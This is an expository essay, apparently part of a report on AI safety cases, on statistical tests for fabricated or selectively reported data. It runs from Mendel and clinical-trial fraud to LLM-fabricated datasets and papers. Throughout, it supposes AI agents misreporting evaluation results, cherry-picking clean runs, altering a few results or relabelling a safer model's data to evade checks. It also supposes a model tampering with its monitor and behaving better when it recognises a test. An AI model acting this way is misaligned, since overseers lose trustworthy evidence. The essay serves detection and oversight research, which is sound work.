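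Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, confirmed Fisher's chi-square calculation by simulation and offered a milder explanation. If Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit was among the worst 20% or so, and reported the better of the two results, a chi-square total as low as his would occur about a third of the time. Mendel mentioned several further experiments without giving their figures, but in the one case where he clearly described repeating a poor result, he reported both results. Pires and Branco regard this kind of selection as unconscious bias rather than fraud. It would still be selective reporting, and an agent that reruns disappointing evaluations and keeps the better scores would leave the same pattern.

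Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, dispute that there is an anomaly. They argue that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added their statistics as if they were independent. They also doubt that Mendel raised exactly ten offspring every time. In their own analysis, his ratios are unremarkable. Experts still disagree, after 90 years and dozens of papers, about whether there is anything to explain, but nobody doubts that Mendel's theory was basically right, even if his data look suspicious.

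### Standard deviations that are too alike

Simonsohn's method doesn't need a theory that predicts the results, as Fisher's did, because it compares groups within a study. He noticed a psychology paper in which people served hot sauce to a stranger after walking up to a stage, walking down to an orchestra pit or staying where they were. The average servings differed widely, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.1, 24.6 and 25.7.

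With only 15 people in each group, a standard deviation of 25 grams should vary by about 4.6 grams from sample to sample through chance alone. Simonsohn simulated the study 100,000 times, drawing three groups of 15 from bell-shaped distributions with the reported averages. He gave all three distributions the same standard deviation, which made similar results more likely. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulated studies had standard deviations as close together as the reported ones.

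A 1.3% chance is weak grounds for an accusation, so he combined all three experiments in the paper. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as those reported. He also checked papers by other researchers who had used similar methods, and their standard deviations varied much more. When he obtained the raw data, he repeated the simulation using values drawn from it, in case their distribution was unusual, and got much the same result.

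In another psychologist's study, the averages were too alike. Twelve groups had taken a general knowledge quiz, and the theory predicted low scores for six of them. Those six averages ranged only from 9.07 to 9.78, although chance should have shifted each by about 0.75. In simulations of all twelve groups, 21 of 100,000 runs gave averages this similar. The psychologist suggested that he might have marked two questions wrongly, but marking errors add noise, and the data had too little noise.

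Universities investigated both researchers, and both resigned. Simonsohn called the cases fraud in his draft, but the published abstract of *Just Post It* calls them suspected fraud.

### Baseline differences in clinical trials

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so before treatment begins the groups should differ in age, weight and blood pressure only by chance. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, used this to test whether trials had been properly randomised. KAZU's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits* (2018) recounts that when he complained to a journal about suspicious trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, the editor challenged him to prove his suspicions. Carlisle learned the statistics, analysed more than 160 of Fujii's trials, and found it almost impossible that Fujii had randomised people properly. Journals have since retracted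 more than 160 of Fujii's papers.

*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) describes the current version of the method. The investigator uses the published averages and standard deviations to recalculate the p-value for the difference between the groups on each baseline measurement. In properly randomised trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The investigator then combines each trial's p-values into one, which will be close to one end of that range if the groups are too similar and close to the other if they are too different.

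Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied the test to 5,087 trials from eight journals, using 72,261 averages. The combined value was within 0.05 of either end in 15.2% of unretracted trials and 43% of retracted ones, compared with the 10% that chance would produce. At a stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, Carlisle flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials (1.6%), where chance would produce about one at most, and 8 of the 72 retracted trials (11%).

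The strict test therefore flagged retracted trials about seven times as often as the others. This is useful evidence, but seven of the eight flagged retractions came from Fujii's group, so the ratio may mostly reflect how one group invented data. The test also missed 64 of the 72 retracted trials, though journals may have retracted some of those for reasons unrelated to false data.

Carlisle flagged 11 of 934 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the journal's follow-up gives a rare look at what causes such flags. Springston's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial* reports that in five of the trials, researchers had confused the standard deviation with the standard error, a smaller number that describes the uncertainty of an average. Another was a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet with more than 7,400 participants. The lead researcher audited the trial and found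 that couples had received the same diet and that one site had assigned a whole village together. KAZU reports that this affected about 14% of participants, while NEJM Journal Watch puts the figure at about 20%. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version with similar results but more cautious conclusions.

Six of the 11 flags led to a correction, and one of those six also led to the discovery of a serious flaw that most of the trial's investigators had not known about. None of the six turned out to involve fraud.

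### Digits, duplicates and missing correlations

Other tests need the individual values. A final-digit test counts how often each digit from 0 to 9 comes last. In precise measurements that spread over a wide range, the last digit is practically random, so among 1,000 running times in milliseconds each digit should come last about 100 times, give or take about 10. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. The test doesn't work if the instrument rounds, the numbers are small, or many runs hit the same time limit.

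An even spread of digits can be a warning sign when people are asked what they would pay for something, because they usually give a round figure. Simonsohn examined a T-shirt study by the psychologist with the quiz data and found that only about 20% of the prices were multiples of five, which is the share random numbers would produce. The share was usually much higher in comparable studies.

Under Benford's law, a number starts with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Many collections of numbers that span several powers of ten follow the law, but it fails when the numbers have a narrow range or a fixed maximum. It is useless for test scores between 80% and 95%, for example, because they all start with 8 or 9. The number of tokens in each transcript might follow it if some runs last seconds and others days, but an investigator should first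 check that honest transcripts from the same evaluation do.

Duplicates are easier to understand. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found that coin-size estimates from 25 people in one of a paper's experiments and 24 in another were almost identical when sorted. It also found four anomalies in the data from a field experiment on dishonesty, in which customers reported their car mileage to an insurer. Two of the four were that many rows looked like slightly altered copies of others, and that the distances driven were spread almost evenly up to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, a pattern that real driving does not produce.

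A forger who avoids copying must still reproduce the relationships between real measurements. In the T-shirt study, each person priced two nearly identical black shirts. People willing to pay more for one should generally pay more for the other, but the correlation was −0.67 in the suspect data, compared with 0.80 when Simonsohn ran the study himself. In the coin paper, ratings of shame and embarrassment were also negatively correlated, although people who feel one usually feel the other.

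Evaluation data should have many such relationships. Longer runs use more tokens, two competent graders mostly agree, and questions that one model gets wrong are often missed by related models too. An agent that fabricates failures for Tarn 3 by scattering them at random would probably not reproduce the overlap between related models, and a developer could check for it by comparing the failures with Tarn 2's. Duplicates are harder to interpret, since a model can give the same answer twice without any fabrication.

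### Ten repeats of the same evaluation

Suppose the developer runs a 100-question test on Tarn 3 ten times. Tarn 3 scores 90% in eight runs, 89% in one and 91% in another, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points. A reviewer wonders whether an agent ran the test once and invented the other nine scores.

The simplest model treats each answer as a separate draw with a 90% chance of passing. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. To compare the observed standard deviation of 0.5 with this, the reviewer multiplies the number of runs minus one by the ratio of the observed variance to the expected variance, which gives 9 × 0.5² / 3² = 0.25. This is a chi-square statistic on 9 degrees of freedom, so it should be around 9. The chance of a value of 0.25 or less is about 1.5 in a million.

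That looks damning, but the calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that Tarn 3 always passes the same 90 questions and always fails the other 10. Every honest run then scores exactly 90%, and the standard deviation is zero. If question *i* has its own chance *pᵢ* of a pass and the answers are independent, the variance of the score over *n* questions is:

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *n*²

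A question that Tarn 3 always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum, while one it passes half the time adds the most, 0.25. The standard deviation can therefore differ widely even when the average score is almost the same.

| How Tarn 3 does on the 100 questions | Average score | Standard deviation of honest repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Passes each one 90% of the time | 90% | 3.0 points |
| Always passes 80, passes 20 half the time | 90% | 2.2 points |
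| Always passes 89, always fails 10, passes 1 half the time | 89.5% | 0.5 points |
| Always passes 90, always fails 10 | 90% | 0 |

For a given average, unequal difficulty can only reduce the variance. The binomial figure is therefore a maximum when answers are independent, so a reviewer who uses it to look for too little variation will raise false alarms. It is better for detecting too much variation. If the ten scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, unequal difficulty couldn't explain it, and something must have made many answers in a run succeed or fail together.

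The binomial model would be right if every run used 100 new questions from a large pool, since each run would then include a different mix of easy and hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the score on each question into the model's average on that question and a random part that changes between attempts. When every run repeats the same questions, only the random part makes the results vary.

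Real repeated runs can vary much less than the binomial model predicts. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) gave three models 993 questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, five times for each of three prompt styles. DeepSeek Chat 3.2 scored around 90%, so the binomial model predicts a standard deviation of over 0.9 points. The actual standard deviations for its three prompts were between 0.17 and 0.34 points. A reviewer who trusted the binomial model would conclude that honest testing had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing three results this steady.

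Nobody has reason to suspect these results. A model was usually either right with every prompt or wrong with every prompt, and on some questions all three models gave the same wrong answer every time. Vilar and colleagues themselves warn that a model can give stable answers and still be systematically wrong.

### Temperature, cached answers and shared prompts

An evaluation's settings also affect how much honest repeats vary. A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each word. At zero, it nearly always takes the most probable word, so most questions have a *pᵢ* close to 0 or 1 and the score barely changes, though small differences in hardware arithmetic can still change an occasional answer. At a higher temperature, the same model's score on the same questions may vary by several points.

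Evaluation software often caches answers, returning a saved copy when a question is repeated, so ten runs can be one run and nine copies of it. A developer that reports these as ten independent runs has overstated its evidence, though not necessarily dishonestly. If the software cached only some of the answers, the score will still vary a little, which makes the caching harder to notice.

Shared prompts can increase or decrease the variation between runs. Using the same wording in every run removes the differences that other wordings would have produced. But if the developer changes the instructions between runs, and all the questions in a run share them, one confusing instruction can lower the scores on many questions at once. Each pair of questions that tend to succeed or fail together then adds to the variance. Questions about the same passage of text can have a similar effect. *Adding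 Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the estimated uncertainty of a score.

The reviewer can't separate all these explanations using ten totals alone, but results for each question help a lot. If the same ten questions failed nearly every time, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.5. But if each question failed in about one run out of ten, the formula predicts about 3 points, and it is hard to see why the totals would stay so close to 90. An agent would produce that pattern if it chose a score of about 90 for each run and then scattered the failures at random.

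An agent could copy one real run nine times and change an answer or two, and the question-level results would look like those of a very consistent model. So the reviewer also needs genuine repeats for comparison, which someone else should run with the same model version, questions, prompts and temperature, and with caching switched off. If ten of those also vary by about 0.5 points, there is much less reason for suspicion. If they vary by 3 points, so large a difference between the two sets would arise by chance only about 5 times in a million. This calculation doesn't assume that the questions are equally hard. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) similarly measured how much a model varies by sampling five answers to every question.

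### False alarms

Carlisle's critics found that his test assumes a pattern of random variation that genuine clinical trial data may not follow, which is much the same problem that unequal difficulty causes in repeated evaluations. Their most serious complaint is that baseline measurements are related. If one group happens to include heavier people, it will probably also have higher blood pressure, so a method that treats weight and blood pressure as independent counts the same chance difference twice.

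Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, measured how correlation between measurements affects a closely related test, which pools the p-values from many trials. They simulated 31 properly randomised trials with 17 measurements each. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, and it did when the measurements were unrelated. When the measurements had a correlation of 0.4, the false alarm rate rose to between 13% and 20%, depending on the test and the mix of measurements. With stronger and more varied correlations, it reached 45%.

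Rounding can also make groups look too similar. If their average ages are 45.23 and 45.17 and the paper prints 45.2 for both, the recalculated difference is zero. Skewed data can also distort p-values. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* (Bland, 2013) describes simulations in which a standard test on skewed data gave p-values below 0.05 only 3.7% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Bland notes that age, which nearly every trial reports, seldom follows a bell-shaped curve.

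Carlisle had anticipated some of this. When simulations suggested that his original chi-squared method was wrong, he and his colleagues corrected it and tested alternatives. His later method calculates each p-value in two or three ways and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which is usually the least suspicious. He also accepted that correlation, unintentional error and poor methods might have contributed to the excess in his survey, along with fraud. The paper's title mentions "other reasons" to allow for these causes. StatsChat (2017) stressed that the hypothesis he tested wasn't about fraud at all, and added that confusing a standard deviation with a standard error would, if anything, be evidence against fraud.

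Later work partly supports him. Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found 26.2% at the extremes, against an expected 10%. They found no significant effect of rounding, and confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain only about a fifth of the extreme results. Correlation between the measurements mattered much more. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all of them lowered the share to 17.1%, and an implausibly high 0.8 lowered it to 9.2%, which would leave no excess to explain. Most of the extreme trials also had groups that were too different, whereas a careless forger usually makes them too similar.

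One remedy is to compare suspicious trials with real ones instead of with theory. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* used the p-values from a large collection of authentic trials as its standard. An AI developer could build a similar collection from its own past evaluations, provided that people had checked them and an untrustworthy model hadn't produced them.

Running many tests creates false alarms even when every assumption holds. If a reviewer applies 20 independent tests to an honest report and flags any result with a chance below 5%, at least one test will raise a flag 64% of the time. The problem is worse if the reviewer notices something odd and then designs a test for it, because any large data set has some odd feature. Simonsohn worried about this because he had run his simulations only after the standard deviations looked too similar to him, so he checked other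 papers by the same researchers for the same anomaly and found it.

A small p-value is also easy to misread as the chance that the data are honest. The fairly poor forensic test from the earlier calculation detects half of compromised evidence and wrongly flags 5% of honest evidence. If 100 of 10,000 evaluation reports contain compromised evidence, the test flags 50 of those and 495 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged reports are compromised. That share would be higher among reports that a reviewer already had good reason to doubt.

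For these reasons, an anomaly justifies only an inquiry. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) argues that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish the cause. Simonsohn recommends checking several papers, comparing them with similar work by others, obtaining the raw data, and contacting the researchers privately with plenty of time to reply. If suspicions remain, he would report them only to a body responsible for investigating misconduct.

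Most of that advice protects people from false accusations. Reviewers of a safety case need less of this caution, because they can decline to rely on a result without accusing anyone. If the developer can't explain why Tarn 3's scores are so steady, that is an undermining defeater. Running the 100 questions ten more times would usually be an easy way to start finding out why.

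## How the tests fare against data fabricated by language models

Investigators developed their tests of variation by studying people who invent data, and a language model may make different mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have had models fabricate trials, tables and whole papers, then measured how much of it their checks caught.

### The fake eye trial of 2023

In November 2023, a team led by the eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare published a fabricated clinical trial. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the team asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for data on 300 patients who had received one of two kinds of corneal transplant. The team wanted the data to show that one operation was better, and GPT-4 produced data that did. A real trial with 77 patients had found the two about equal.

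The journal *Nature* asked two specialists, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the data. AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) reports that they found many patients whose names didn't fit their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between patients' vision before and after surgery. However, the eye-imaging measurements passed the test for unusual digits.

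The researcher Matthias Wjst found further flaws in the dataset with a short program, which he describes in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* The dataset had no missing values, which hardly ever happens in a real trial, and some patients had non-urgent surgery at a weekend. Wjst disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about one of their main signs, because he did not expect vision before and after surgery to be closely correlated. Several of the other signs could be recognized without statistics by someone with some knowledge of how hospitals work.

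### Data sets from newer models

An editor told *Nature* at the time that AI could easily get around such checks once people knew what the screening looked for. Members of the original team, now joined by Wjst, tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three imaginary eye studies and found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 checks (33.9%). They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding detection. For its 12 data sets, they found signs of fabrication in only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of the data sets passed as authentic.

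The abstract mentions no genuine data sets, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine data sets, genuine data would produce about 15 flags in 304 checks, and with roughly 25 independent checks each, about 3 in 12 data sets would pass them all. The improved fakes did about as well. Some checks, such as the one for weekend appointments, should rarely flag real data, so the remaining 14 flags may still be evidence of fabrication.

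Newer models still have trouble reproducing statistical relationships that their prompts don't describe. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models the averages, spreads and ranges of measurements from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, and asked each model to invent 1,000 patients. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the averages almost exactly. The correlation between the amount of rehabilitation and the length of the hospital stay was 0.73 in the real records, 0.84 in Gemini's data, 0.41 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.02 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

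Anyone with real hospital records for comparison could have noticed all three differences. But the study measured how realistic the data were and gave no detection or false-alarm rate. Each model made one attempt and was not told to fool anyone. An agent forging AI evaluation results would probably also have access to the developer's past results, and could measure the correlations in them.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that when language models invent survey answers, they avoid the ends of the rating scale more than people do. Comparisons based on correlations miss this difference.

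Detection gets harder when a generator has learned from the real data. In *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) used 14 public tables and four generators trained on them. None of the generators was a language model. The detector judged single rows, half of them real, from tables it had not seen before. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging a whole table could be more reliable because it has thousands of rows, unless the detector makes the same mistake on most of them.

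### Fabricated papers and their reviewers

Reviewers often have only a finished report, so Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, built a detector that judges language-processing papers by their tables of results. They found that models imitate table headings well, but the numbers they make up have more repeated values and smoother trends than real experiments produce.

The detector was trained on genuine papers and papers fabricated by GPT-4o, from a collection of 1,988. On other papers from the same collection, it caught 93.3% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the genuine ones. On a new set of 197 papers fabricated by GPT-5.2 and 203 genuine ones, it had the same false-alarm rate but caught only 21.8% of the fabrications. GPT-5.2's fabrications may be more convincing, or the detector may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o. Either way, a developer that tunes a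 detector on one model's fabrications can't assume it will work on the next model's.

People did not do especially well either. Three doctoral students judged 50 tables, half of them fabricated, and scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sample was very small, and the students saw the tables without the papers around them.

AI reviewers can make matters worse by endorsing fabricated research. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and had three other OpenAI models review them. It set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a conference that accepts about 32% of papers. The reviewers accepted 32–67% of the fabricated papers at the stricter threshold and 49–82% at the more lenient one, depending on the kind of paper. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31–52%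 of the papers, but reviewers who did so often gave the paper a passing score anyway.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers 50 genuine and 50 fabricated papers and told them to look for fabrication. The reviewers raised concerns about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, yet acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were genuine. In another version, the models only looked for fabrication.

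The rates in these two studies show how strongly a clean result suggests that a paper is genuine. The result's likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine paper gets no flag, divided by the chance that a fabricated one gets no flag.

| Detector | Fabricated papers caught | Genuine papers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o papers | 93.3% | 5.4% | 14 |
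| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 papers | 21.8% | 5.4% | 1.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, o3 | 98% | 84% | 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 24% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, o4-mini | 64% | 74% | 0.7 |

o3 seems to do well, but it flagged nearly every paper, and its figure of 8 depends on a single fabricated paper that it missed. When o4-mini found no problem with a paper, that was slight evidence that the paper was fabricated. All three reviewers are old models by now, and newer ones may well be better both at detecting fabricated papers and at producing them.

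### Auditors who can open the files

Those reviewers saw only the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that AI auditors were much better at spotting flaws in AI-run research when they also had its logs and code. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of auditing on 60 complete records of AI agents doing research, in which 17 experts had marked violations such as misreported results. Two models from different companies searched each record, one proposing violations and the other checking them. They found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of their findings were correct by the experts' judgement.

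These are good results for records that averaged about 800 steps. But when Siow and colleagues applied the method to 300 other records, it flagged violations in 299. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a flag alone and would have to read the findings, roughly one in eight of which might be wrong. The agents also had no particular reason to hide their actions from an auditor.

An auditor who has the files may still not look in the right one. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 AI auditors noticed. The summary the auditors consulted didn't give the true value but pointed to another file that did. In two other cases, 5 of 9 and 7 of 9 auditors caught the error. If auditors all stop at the same summary, adding more of them helps less than it would if they missed errors independently.

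Real numbers taken from the wrong place may be a bigger problem than fabricated ones. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers by AI agents, of which an AI judge had passed only 21 for integrity. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the files would accept 87–95% of those. The pass rate also depends on the judge, since a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

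The files are often missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 collections of code and results from automated research agents, and a data set or trained model was unavailable for 79 of them.

### The limit of tests of distribution

Tests of distribution can't catch a good enough forger, however cleverly someone designs them. Suppose that a test catches a share D of forged data sets and wrongly flags a share A of honest ones. Then

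D − A ≤ d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the forger's method and the real process give to any set of possible results. If the forger draws the data from a perfect statistical model of the real process, d is zero. A test that catches half of the forgeries must then flag half of the honest data too, and its result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Fabricated data can pass a test even if the forger's model is imperfect, as long as the sample is too small to reveal the error. With 1,000 patients in each data set, Gemini's correlation of 0.84 is about six standard errors from the real 0.73. With 20 in each, the difference would be less than one standard error, and nobody could tell it from chance. Many safety evaluations are closer to the second case, with only a few dozen tasks.

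Statisticians can still improve the tests against forgers who know only part of what to imitate. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) presents tests designed to catch people who manipulate numbers with Benford's law in mind, using the slight errors that remain in their digits. In simulations, these tests did better than older ones.

A forger can also choose which process to imitate. Tarn 2 could put Tarn 3's name on genuine results from a safer model, without needing to know how Tarn 3 behaves. The digits, spread and correlations would all be real. Unless reviewers have trustworthy results from Tarn 3 for comparison, they can only say that the data look like the results of some honest evaluation.

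Careless work is more likely to be caught, because an agent that fills in 50 missing results from memory hasn't built a statistical model of the data, and errors from a bug aren't tailored to pass the tests. The 2023 trial failed for similar reasons, and many real forgeries by agents in a hurry might too.

### What is harder to fake

Some evidence is harder to forge because someone else holds part of it. Wjst pointed out that the fake eye trial had no entry in a trial registry and no backup data for an inquiry to request. Likewise, if an agent invents 50 runs, the company that rents out the computers will have no record of them. To hide this, the agent would have to change records it may not be able to reach, or even know about.

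Evidence is also harder to fabricate when it includes many records that must agree. A single run can leave a transcript, a token count, start and end times, changed files and a grader's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced some inconsistencies with only 12 measurements per patient. In its invented hospital data, 24 of the 1,000 patients had received more rehabilitation than a generous daily limit allowed for their stay. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini made no such errors, so this check won't catch every forgery.

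If the files are linked closely enough, the easiest way to make them agree is to run the evaluation. A dishonest agent might therefore run it and change only the few results that matter. To lower the failure rate from 3% to 0.4%, it would have to alter 26 runs in 1,000. The other 974 would be genuine, so there would be very little for tests of distribution to detect.

New test runs can expose fabricated data even if the data are statistically perfect, because a forger can't copy results that don't exist yet. Suppose that the report gives Tarn 3's failure rate as 0.4% when it is really 3%, and a reviewer has someone else carry out 200 new runs. Four or more failures would occur about 85% of the time at a true rate of 3%, but less than 1% of the time at 0.4%, so the new runs would usually expose the false report. They wouldn't help if Tarn 3 recognised them as a check and behaved better, or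 if Tarn 2 also graded them.

### Whether statistical forensics is obsolete

*Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials science, cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-made ones. Experts were right only 40–51% of the time. People do better in some fields, particularly when they know to look for fakes. EMJ's *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always* describes a study in which 17 radiologists saw 154 X-rays, half of them made by GPT-4o. Only 41% of the radiologists suspected anything before they learned the purpose of the study. Afterwards, they classified 75% of the images correctly.

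The tests' own results are the best evidence that they are becoming obsolete. Detailed instructions cut the flags in the eye data from 103 to 14, and changing the model cut the table detector's success rate from 93% to 22%.

Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, expect any single check to become less effective as forgers adapt to it, so they propose combining statistical tests with trial registrations, the authors' histories and human judgement. They cite an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them, which suggests that checks of raw data can still detect many cases.

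*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that an AI survey respondent passed 99.8% of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials. A reply from ResearchDMR objects that survey companies also check account histories, devices and patterns across many respondents, and that Westwood's respondent never had to pass those checks. The objection is reasonable, but the reply doesn't show that those checks would have caught the AI respondent.

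None of these studies tested a full combination of checks against a forger who knew about all of them, so the argument for layering checks rests partly on principle. It is a good argument when the checks fail for different reasons. The improved eye data did better on many statistical checks at once because the same set of instructions prepared the model for all of them. Another test of digits or correlations would therefore have made the forgery little harder, but a request for the registry entry would have exposed even the four data sets that passed.

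Statistical tests are still worth running because they take little effort and a flag can lead to the discovery of a real error, but a clean result offers little reassurance. In the earlier calculation, a forensic test that caught half of all compromised evidence raised the likelihood ratio for Tarn 3's three passes from 8.6 to 16. A test that performed only as well as the table detector did on GPT-5.2's papers would raise it to about 10.

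## Finding results that were left out

An agent can mislead without inventing data by choosing which real results to report. Every number is then true, and the digits and correlations look right because real runs produced them. But a reader of the report can't see the results that were left out.

### One clean test out of ten

Suppose Tarn 3 tampers with its monitor in 5% of trials. A test of 50 trials will show no tampering about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If an agent tries ten versions of the test, perhaps with different prompts or time limits, and the results are independent, at least one version will show no tampering about 55% of the time. The agent can then truthfully report 0 failures in 50 trials.

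| Versions tried | Chance that at least one shows no failures | Failure rates that a clean result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | above 5.8% |
| 3 | 21% | above 7.8% |
| 10 | 55% | above 10.0% |
| 20 | 80% | above 11.3% |

The last column gives the failure rate above which a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A reader who thinks only one test was run will rule out rates above 5.8%, but the evidence only rules out rates above 10%. The likelihood ratio falls even more. If a safe model tampers in 0.1% of trials, the ratio is about 12 for a single clean test and 1.8 for the best of ten.

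Versions of one test usually share tasks, so their results aren't fully independent and 55% is probably too high. But if the agent had reported all ten versions, readers would have seen about 25 failures in 500 trials.

A team can leave out results without intending to. When a test fails, the team will often look for a bug in it, fix the bug and run the test again, then stop looking once the test passes. In 2011, psychologists discovered how much such flexibility matters. Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) recounts simulations in which a few common tricks raised the chance of a false positive from 1 in 20 to nearly 1 in 2. With those tricks, a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist would need only about 18 studies to get nine significant results, instead of 180.

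### Looking for gaps in a set of studies

Statisticians have built several tools to detect missing results, mostly because journals prefer positive findings and researchers leave the others unpublished. The oldest in common use is the funnel plot, which plots each study's estimate of an effect against the precision of that estimate. Small studies should scatter widely around the true value and large ones should cluster near it, forming a funnel. If researchers have withheld small studies with unwelcome results, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

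Treating a lopsided funnel plot as a sign of missing results assumes that small and large studies measure the same thing. In medicine they often don't, since a small trial may enrol sicker patients. In AI evaluations, the funnel is also lopsided when the true failure rate is close to zero, even if nothing is missing, because a failure rate can't go below zero.

The excess-significance test compares the number of significant results with the number expected from each study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Ten studies with 50% power should produce about five significant results, and all ten would be significant only about once in 1,000 times. The test's weak point is that power depends on the true size of the effect, which researchers usually estimate from the same studies. If selection has exaggerated the effect, the estimated power will be too high and the excess will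 disappear.

P-curve, which Simonsohn helped develop, uses only the significant results because it assumes that most of the missing ones weren't significant. If there is no real effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect pushes them towards zero, and researchers who adjust an analysis until it barely reaches significance may produce a cluster just below 0.05. The test divides each p-value by 0.05, converts the result to a position on a bell curve, and combines the positions. In an example from *P-curve works in practice* (Simonsohn, 2025), five p-values of 0.01 give a combined p-value of 0.03, so selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain them.

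Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend that nobody use these tests. They show that one p-value very close to 0.05 can cancel out several strong results, and that the verdict can get weaker when a study gets stronger. They also cite an earlier argument by Ulrich and Miller that the original p-curve fails to detect a researcher who runs several tests and reports only the smallest p-value, which is close to what the agent with ten versions did. P-curve's developers later added a stricter version that uses only p-values below 0.025.

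Simonsohn accepts that p-curve can behave in these ways but thinks it rarely does. When he simulated sets of about ten studies and made every result slightly stronger, the verdict got weaker in at most 2.8% of cases. This is a decent answer to the complaint about weaker verdicts, but it doesn't help with the choice of which studies to include. One p-curve analysis of 34 studies of "power posing", the idea that an expansive posture makes people bolder, suggested the evidence was lacking. Another team added 21 studies and found "clear" evidence.

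Z-curve makes more use of the distribution of results. It converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero, and fits a mixture of bell curves to the significant ones. It then uses the fit to estimate the studies' average power and how many nonsignificant results are probably missing. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve?* (2026), a defence by one of z-curve's developers, argues that z-curve handles differences in power between studies better than p-curve does. P-curve predicted that 91% of the studies in a large psychology project would replicate, but 36% did. Erik believes z-curve has problems similar to p-curve's (*Concerns about the z-curve method*, 2026).

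### Why these tools suit a safety case poorly

All four tools need many comparable studies. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed 270 published p-curve analyses. The largest group, which found real evidence and no sign that it was absent, had a median of 19 results per analysis. A safety case may have only a handful of evaluations that measure different behaviours. Evaluations that measure the same behaviour may overlap heavily, as DeepMind's awareness tests did.

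P-curve and z-curve also discard null results, which matter most here. They were designed for fields in which researchers want to find an effect, whereas a safety team usually hopes to find none. Ten evaluations that found no tampering would give p-curve no data.

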